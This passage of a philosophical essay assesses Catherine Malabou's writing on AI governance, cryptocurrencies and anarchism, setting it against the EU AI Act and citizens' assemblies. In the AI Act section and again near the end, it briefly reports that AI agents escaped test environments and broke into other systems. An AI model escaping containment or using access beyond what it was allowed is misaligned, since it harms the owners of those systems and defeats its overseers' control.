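In its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked for common definitions, a register of advanced robots and a code of conduct for engineers. It also asked the Commission to consider an agency staffed by regulators and outside experts. The public would get a "structured public dialogue". Malabou found this inadequate and called for consulting cybercitizens. She doesn't mention that Parliament also considered it essential for humans to control intelligent machines "at all times", which is hard to reconcile with her view that the future requires a loss of control.

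The committee's version, which Malabou cites in her notes, had a passage on lost jobs, the viability of welfare systems and a possible tax on robots' work. The full Parliament left it out. Mady Delvaux, who had drafted the report, was disappointed that a right-wing coalition "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market", according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). Malabou's list of subjects for consultation largely overlaps with the missing passage, but she doesn't mention that Parliament cut it.

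The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is much stronger. Since 2 August 2026 it has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. They don't depend on a company's willingness to give up control. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The 2017 definition of a "smart robot" would hardly have covered such agents, because it required some physical body.

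The Act has large exceptions, though, for military uses and for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the research exception covers the agents' tests. The Act is also mostly an exercise of vertical power. Elected politicians passed it and officials enforce it, with advice from scientists and from a forum that includes industry and civil society groups, but ordinary citizens have no body of their own.

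### Forty citizens in Lausanne

A citizens' assembly held in November 2025 at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne where the Blue Brain Project began, came closer to experimental democracy. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how its members were chosen. The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking part of the country. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and able to spend four days on the subject. The organisers drew 40 of them in a lottery, weighted so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views. The weighting corrected some of the bias, reducing the share of people with higher education from 49 percent of the volunteers to 38 percent of the final group. It could not add the views of the nine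 in ten people who never replied.

The participants met over two weekends. They heard from experts and two members of the national parliament, and narrowed eight groups of issues to five. On the last day, they drafted proposals together and settled disagreements by vote. The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers that cause lasting job losses.

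This was closer to Dewey's local community than to Lévy's network. People talked in a room and stressed that they had done so without AI. In their preamble, they included the motto "AI, good servant, bad master" and called for limits on what AI systems may decide by themselves. Malabou hopes that people will share power and also relax their control over the technology, but this group, after deliberating, asked for more control.

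Rancière's warning applies here in a mild form. The EPFL AI Center organised the assembly, helped to pay for it and provided the opening expert. The participants then recommended lasting public funding for AI research at EPFL and other Swiss universities, and on average their view of AI became more favourable. This doesn't show that anyone steered them. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and in the earlier survey 57 percent of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies. Still, an organiser with less to gain would have been better.

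The assembly's proposals were not binding. The EPFL AI Center calls them "a working basis" for academic and political reflection, and its report mentions no authority that had agreed to act on them. Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, but the assembly had no formal link to that procedure.

Ireland has shown how to make such a link. Its citizens' assembly on abortion was only advisory, but the government followed it with a referendum that changed the constitution in 2018. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI, according to *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. A referendum on the assembly's proposals could bind the Irish state. To bind OpenAI or Anthropic, Ireland would need a law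 that covers them, and the main one is the EU's AI Act, which Ireland can't amend alone.

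## What do her anarchist writings add or change?

The AI Act depends on governments to enforce it, and in the postscript Malabou also looked to law. Yet within two months of dating the postscript, she was writing about cryptocurrencies, whose admirers hope to do without governments. *Le Monde* published her article on them on 14 June 2018. Longer essays followed in German in 2019 and in English in 2020, and then a book on anarchism, *Stop Thief!* (French 2022, English 2023).

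Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies run on a blockchain, a record of payments copied across many computers, with no bank in charge. Anyone can check the record and add to it, but the computers have to agree on each new block of entries, which makes old entries very hard to change or erase.

### A wager on money without banks

Malabou signed the Declaration of Currency Independence, for which the software entrepreneur John McAfee was seeking signatures in 2018. It copied the opening of the American Declaration of Independence and rejected state control of money. In *Cryptocurrencies*, the English essay, she asks why a philosopher "who is not a libertarian" would sign it. She says that commercial banks already create money whenever they write a loan into a customer's account, that customers have no access to this process, and that a cryptocurrency might let people control money themselves.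 She calls her signature a wager that a new kind of trust can grow once an algorithm makes it unnecessary to trust bankers.

The wager has gone badly so far. In October 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused McAfee of secretly taking more than $23 million to recommend new coins to his followers. He died in a Spanish prison the next year, before any trial. In 2021 the economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar calculated that about fifty miners, the operators who add new blocks in return for coins, controlled close to half of bitcoin's mining capacity. A blockchain can protect the record of payments, but it can't stop people from selling coins dishonestly, and a few people may still end up running the network.

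Malabou didn't accept the Declaration's contrast between good coins and bad banks. "The enemies are brothers," she writes, because both belong to capitalism, which is now taking an "anarchist turn". She says this turn combines "savage verticality and uncontrollable horizontality". The horizontal part is an economy where people deal directly with one another through platforms, with few rules or institutions to fall back on. The vertical part is a state that has dropped its social functions and makes up for it with police, soldiers and nationalism. This is why she takes seriously the American journalists who asked whether Donald Trump was an anarchist.

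Events have supported her remark about brothers more than the wager. She noted that banks had already seen that blockchain could let them need fewer staff, and in March 2025 Trump ordered the US government to set up a bitcoin reserve.

In the German version, *Kryptowährungen oder die anarchistische Wende des zeitgenössischen Kapitalismus* (2019), Malabou adds a claim missing from the English one: that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon use their authority over politics and the military to dictate the rules of technological development (p. 102). She had hardly mentioned armies in the postscript, so this partly fills the gap, although she gives no example.

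### Chomsky's objection

Some left-wing anarchists proposed calling their own kind of anarchism "acracy", the absence of domination, and the free-market kind "anomie", the absence of common norms. Malabou uses the distinction in English with little complaint, but in German she says it isn't fully convincing (p. 106). Promoters of cryptocurrency promise a system without fraud that everyone can read, which isn't lawlessness. "Automated trust" replaces the social bond (p. 107), and she hopes people will build new forms of community on it.

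When asked in 2017 whether blockchain was a means to anarchy, the linguist and anarchist Noam Chomsky said that no "silver bullet" tool would bring anarchy about, and that people have to organise and practise it. Malabou agrees that nobody should make a fetish of blockchain. But she thinks Chomsky is wrong to treat technology as a mere instrument, because the technology of a period helps determine how people can act together.

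She has a point, since workers who share a factory floor can organise a strike more easily than couriers who meet only through an app. But the couriers' case shows that a technology can keep people apart, so her reply gives no particular reason to expect acracy from blockchain. Chomsky's objection still holds in a weaker form, because people have to do the organising even though the tool matters.

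### What happened to Facebook's currency

Facebook announced its own currency, Libra, in June 2019, while Malabou was working on these essays. People would send it as easily as a text message, and Facebook said it would serve the 1.7 billion people without a bank account. Malabou reports that each of 28 partner companies had put in $10 million to control one node of the network.

Malabou suspects that Libra is closer to "surveillance capitalism", in which companies profit from tracking what people do, than to either state money or bitcoin. She quotes the blockchain researcher Primavera De Filippi, who feared that Facebook could use a passenger's Uber rating to judge whether she would repay a loan, and sell the result to a bank. Even so, Malabou concludes that Libra seems to confirm her thesis that capitalism is taking an anarchist turn. By this stage the thesis is too loose, because if a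 currency with no centre and one controlled by Facebook are both signs of that turn, it's hard to think of a currency that wouldn't be.

Libra never launched. Within weeks, members of the US Congress asked Facebook to halt it, and Visa, Mastercard and eBay left that October. The remaining partners scaled the project down and renamed it Diem. In January 2022 they sold its assets to a Californian bank, after US regulators told them the project could not go ahead. So states, whose disappearance Malabou had described, still had the power to stop one of the world's largest companies from issuing money.

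### De facto and dawning anarchism

*Stop Thief!* links Malabou's anarchist turn to the retreat of the state. In the Italian edition, *Al ladro!* (2023), she says that discovering cryptocurrencies made her aware of what she calls de facto anarchism. In her account, states have shrunk to a shell that protects oligarchies, and everyone else lives in a horizontal world because the state has abandoned them. Her French examples include closed hospitals and schools, subcontracted postal services and the spread of "flexibility" at work. She had attacked that word in 2004, when she thought that plasticity offered a way to resist flexibility.

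Dawning anarchism is what people do deliberately in the same conditions. Malabou mentions the Yellow Vests, who protested in France from 2018, and the *zones à défendre*, sites that activists occupy to block building projects. Such groups manage a struggle or a piece of land together and avoid ties with political parties and unions. She says that resignation and initiative now arise in the same conditions and have become hard to tell apart.

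Cyril Legrand calls Malabou's references to market anarchism and to Trump's anarchism "very perplexing" in *The Anarchism of Intellectuals*, the English version of his 2023 review in La Vie des idées. He argues that anarchism is by definition opposed to the state, and that associating it with deregulation adds to an existing confusion. Deregulation also needs a state to carry it out, as when a government privatises a postal service.

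The best reply is in Malabou's opening chapter, where she grants that anarcho-capitalism has usurped the name of anarchism. She fully accepts that the two are opposed but says the opposition is becoming less visible. The confusion between them is older than her book. She quotes César De Paepe, a Belgian socialist, who remarked in 1874 that the word "an-archy" horrified the bourgeoisie even though their own free-market economists had arrived at the idea of abolishing government.

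Legrand says that what Malabou calls de facto anarchism is really anomie. She could also have answered him with her German essay, where she had argued that a system running on code has rules of its own, so "anomie" is the wrong word for it. That argument works for blockchain but not for the closed hospitals, where "abandonment", a word she uses herself, is clearer than "anarchism" and doesn't insult the anarchists.

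### Who stole what

In the book, Malabou mainly asks whether twentieth-century philosophers committed "a philosophical theft of anarchy from the anarchists" (p. 19), a phrase that O'Dea (2024) quotes with approval in *Review of Stop Thief! Anarchism and Philosophy, by Catherine Malabou*. "Anarchy" had meant chaos until 1840, when Pierre-Joseph Proudhon called himself an anarchist and used the word for a society that has order without rulers. In the twentieth century, several philosophers adopted the concept of anarchy but kept away from anarchism. Malabou devotes a chapter each to Reiner Schürmann, Emmanuel Levinas, Derrida, Michel Foucault, Giorgio Agamben and Rancière. She says that all six questioned the idea that thought or politics must start from a ruling principle, but that none seriously considered that people might live without government.

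Saying this about Derrida, who taught her, takes some courage. But "theft" is too strong for at least one of the six, Foucault. He borrowed a word but explained that he wasn't an anarchist because he couldn't accept an entirely negative view of power, or the idea of a human nature that power has buried. Reviewers also noticed how little space Malabou gives to anarchists. Eric Laursen, an anarchist journalist who liked the book, says in Fifth Estate's *Philosophy's "Thieving Disavowal of Anarchism"* (2025) that she doesn't examine anarchist thought in detail. Legrand goes further and doubts that activists could use such specialised commentary at all.

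### The non-governable

The book's most important new idea is a distinction between the ungovernable and the non-governable (p. 23). A pupil who shouts at a teacher is ungovernable, because she defies the teacher's authority and so takes for granted that it exists. The non-governable is what remains "radically foreign to commanding and obeying", as when friends clear up after a meal without anyone in charge. In *Anarquismo, Estado y lo no-gobernable*, Agüero Águila and Salazar Jaque (2025) treat this distinction as the basis of a new way of thinking about politics.

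Malabou goes much further than the friends would need. She says that governing is impossible, rather than bad, because it can't reach some regions of the mind and of being. In the last chapter, *Being an Anarchist*, she adds that being itself is indifferent to power, and so "the real anarchist is being itself". This is hard to assess. Governments do collect taxes and conscript soldiers, so the claim makes sense only if she means that no command ever controls a whole person.

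The claim may well be true in that form, but it protects nobody. Malabou herself says that slaves are non-governable, because a master dominates them and never "governs" them (p. 82). Something in a person may be beyond any government's reach while a master or a company still controls most of her life.

Malabou finds a natural model for life without command in Peter Kropotkin, the Russian geographer and anarchist. He saw animals in Siberia helping each other survive, and in *Mutual Aid* (1902) he argued that cooperation matters in evolution alongside competition. Malabou says that mutual aid "deposes natural selection from its status as principle". This overstates what he found, because he called mutual aid "A Factor of Evolution" in his subtitle and thought that natural selection favoured species whose members cooperate.

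The last chapter may also help with a problem in the postscript, where Malabou asked people to let go of "the drive to control" (p. 161) without saying what could counteract it. She now takes up the psychoanalyst Nathalie Zaltzman's idea of an "anarchist drive". Freud's death drive undoes bonds, and Zaltzman held that it can serve freedom when the bonds are oppressive. Her example is the Inuit, who in her account could herd reindeer as the Sami do but refuse to domesticate the animals or themselves. Malabou doesn't connect this drive with letting go of control, so the link is an inference. The anarchist drive would better explain why someone leaves a master than why a company founder would give up his own power.

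### When plasticity becomes a sales pitch

Malabou herself links anarchism to plasticity. She takes the link from the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, who wanted a "plastic force" in which no office stays attached to one person and someone who commanded yesterday may take orders today. For Malabou, anarchism has no founding principle to apply, so people must always invent it, and being an anarchist means having this plasticity.

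She then warns that if people pass too quickly over the meaning of this plasticity, it may start to look like a mere "sales pitch", which she calls "a symptom of de facto anarchism and cyber-power". She mocks the pitch as "everything's plastic, away we go." Executives can adopt the language of anarchism without giving up anything. A platform company, for example, can also say that it has no fixed hierarchy and lets everybody shape their own work. In *Cryptocurrencies* she had quoted the chief executive of Danone, the French food company, announcing the end of pyramid-shaped decisions.

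She offers no test for telling the two apart, but Bakunin's description contains one. In it, commander and subordinate can trade places. An Uber driver may choose her hours, but she never gets a turn at setting the fares. The same test works for AI. A developer may sell a model that adapts to each customer, but the customers still have no part in deciding how the company trains it.

Malabou's own example, Audrey Tang, is less clear-cut. Tang, a programmer and self-described "conservative anarchist", joined Taiwan's cabinet in 2016 and took charge of digital affairs. Tang came from g0v, a group of civic hackers who build alternative versions of government websites, which users reach by changing the "o" in the official address to a zero. Malabou asks whether Tang is a symptom of domination or of emancipation and doesn't settle it, though she is plainly drawn to the example. Legrand finds this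 odd, since she spends the book looking for hidden loyalty to government in philosophers and then warms to a minister. He adds that Tang isn't the first anarchist to join a government, since anarchists joined the Republican government in the Spanish Civil War.

Taiwan's record suggests Malabou was right to be interested. In 2015 the government held an online consultation on regulating Uber. It used software to find statements that opposing groups could agree on, and several of these shaped the new rules. In March 2024 Tang's ministry asked more than 400 citizens, recruited by random text messages, to discuss scam advertisements that use AI-generated likenesses of famous people. That July, Taiwan's parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers. In both cases citizens deliberated as equals, and a state then had to impose the result on the companies.

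### The postscript four years later

Malabou had already called for "communal decision making, based on connected dialogue and mutual aid" in the postscript (p. 154). *Stop Thief!* keeps both parts of this proposal and draws on Kropotkin to support mutual aid.

Malabou has become less enthusiastic about decentralised technology. In the postscript she quoted Frédéric Charles, who compared blockchain favourably with social networks because it was decentralised and "based on trust" (p. 157). She soon pointed out herself that Bitcoin's inventor had designed it to work without trust. In the book, she counts "cyber-anarchism" among the most visible symptoms of de facto anarchism. She still acknowledges in a note that blockchain has uses for cooperation and solidarity, but she no longer treats decentralisation as a good sign in itself.

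Her view of law changes more sharply. In 2018 she was interested that the European Union was taking the initiative on robots (p. 160), and her slogan was "Regulate to leave us free" (p. 161). In the opening chapter of *Stop Thief!*, she describes the EU as a sad example of institutions that can't deal with poverty, migration or the ecological crisis, and says there is nothing more to expect from above. If governing is impossible, it's unclear what an international law on AI could do. A company would have to obey even a rule it had voted against, which is a problem for the possible reply that rules people make together aren't commands.

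Malabou seems aware of the difficulty. In the last chapter she describes people who are angry at their governments and also, "without contradiction", angry that no government effectively regulates the "uberized jungle" they live in. This is believable, but it doesn't settle whether they should ask for a regulator.

She doesn't discuss AI in the opening or closing chapter, so readers who want to apply the non-governable to it have to do so themselves. Her definitions do rule out calling the OpenAI agents that broke into other systems in 2026 non-governable. They fit her description of the ungovernable, which she compares to a vehicle that nobody can steer, but they were still working on a company's tasks and so were not free of commanding and obeying. Nothing in her anarchism gives a reason to celebrate them.

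### Property after the revolution

In 2024 Malabou published a book on Proudhon and private property, *Il n'y a pas eu de Révolution* ("There Was No Revolution"), which Autonomies' *Catherine Malabou* (2024) welcomed as a close reading of his *What Is Property?*. The title is Proudhon's judgment of 1789, and Crétois's *In Praise of the Unpropertied* explains how Malabou defends it. Under the old regime, a lord could seize the belongings of a foreigner who died without heirs, a right called *droit d'aubaine*. The Revolution abolished feudal privileges, but Proudhon saw the same power to dispossess people surviving in rent, interest and the profit an owner makes from other people's work.

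She applies this to the digital economy and changes her earlier position. In the cryptocurrency essays she drew on the economist Jeremy Rifkin, who expected online "collaborative commons" to grow up alongside the capitalist market. Now she rejects a prediction from another of his books, that access will replace ownership. Even if people stream a film instead of buying it, somebody must own the equipment that delivers it, and the owner can charge everyone else for access. Crétois compares this arrangement to what the economist Cédric Durand calls techno-feudalism.

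The book's argument fits AI closely, though Crétois doesn't mention AI in his account of it. Someone who pays a monthly fee for a model owns neither its weights nor the data centre it runs in, and the developer can raise the price or withdraw the model. In 2017 Malabou wrote that intelligence belongs to nobody and said little about who owned the machines. Her later argument about access would let her explain why that ownership matters even if intelligence has no owner.

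Malabou is drawn to common ownership as a remedy, but she also writes that "No one belongs to anyone" (p. 224), and for her this includes belonging to a community. A city that ran its own AI model could still use it to watch its residents. She doesn't propose a form of ownership that would prevent this, because she thinks anarchists should refuse to impose any single political ideal, including their own.
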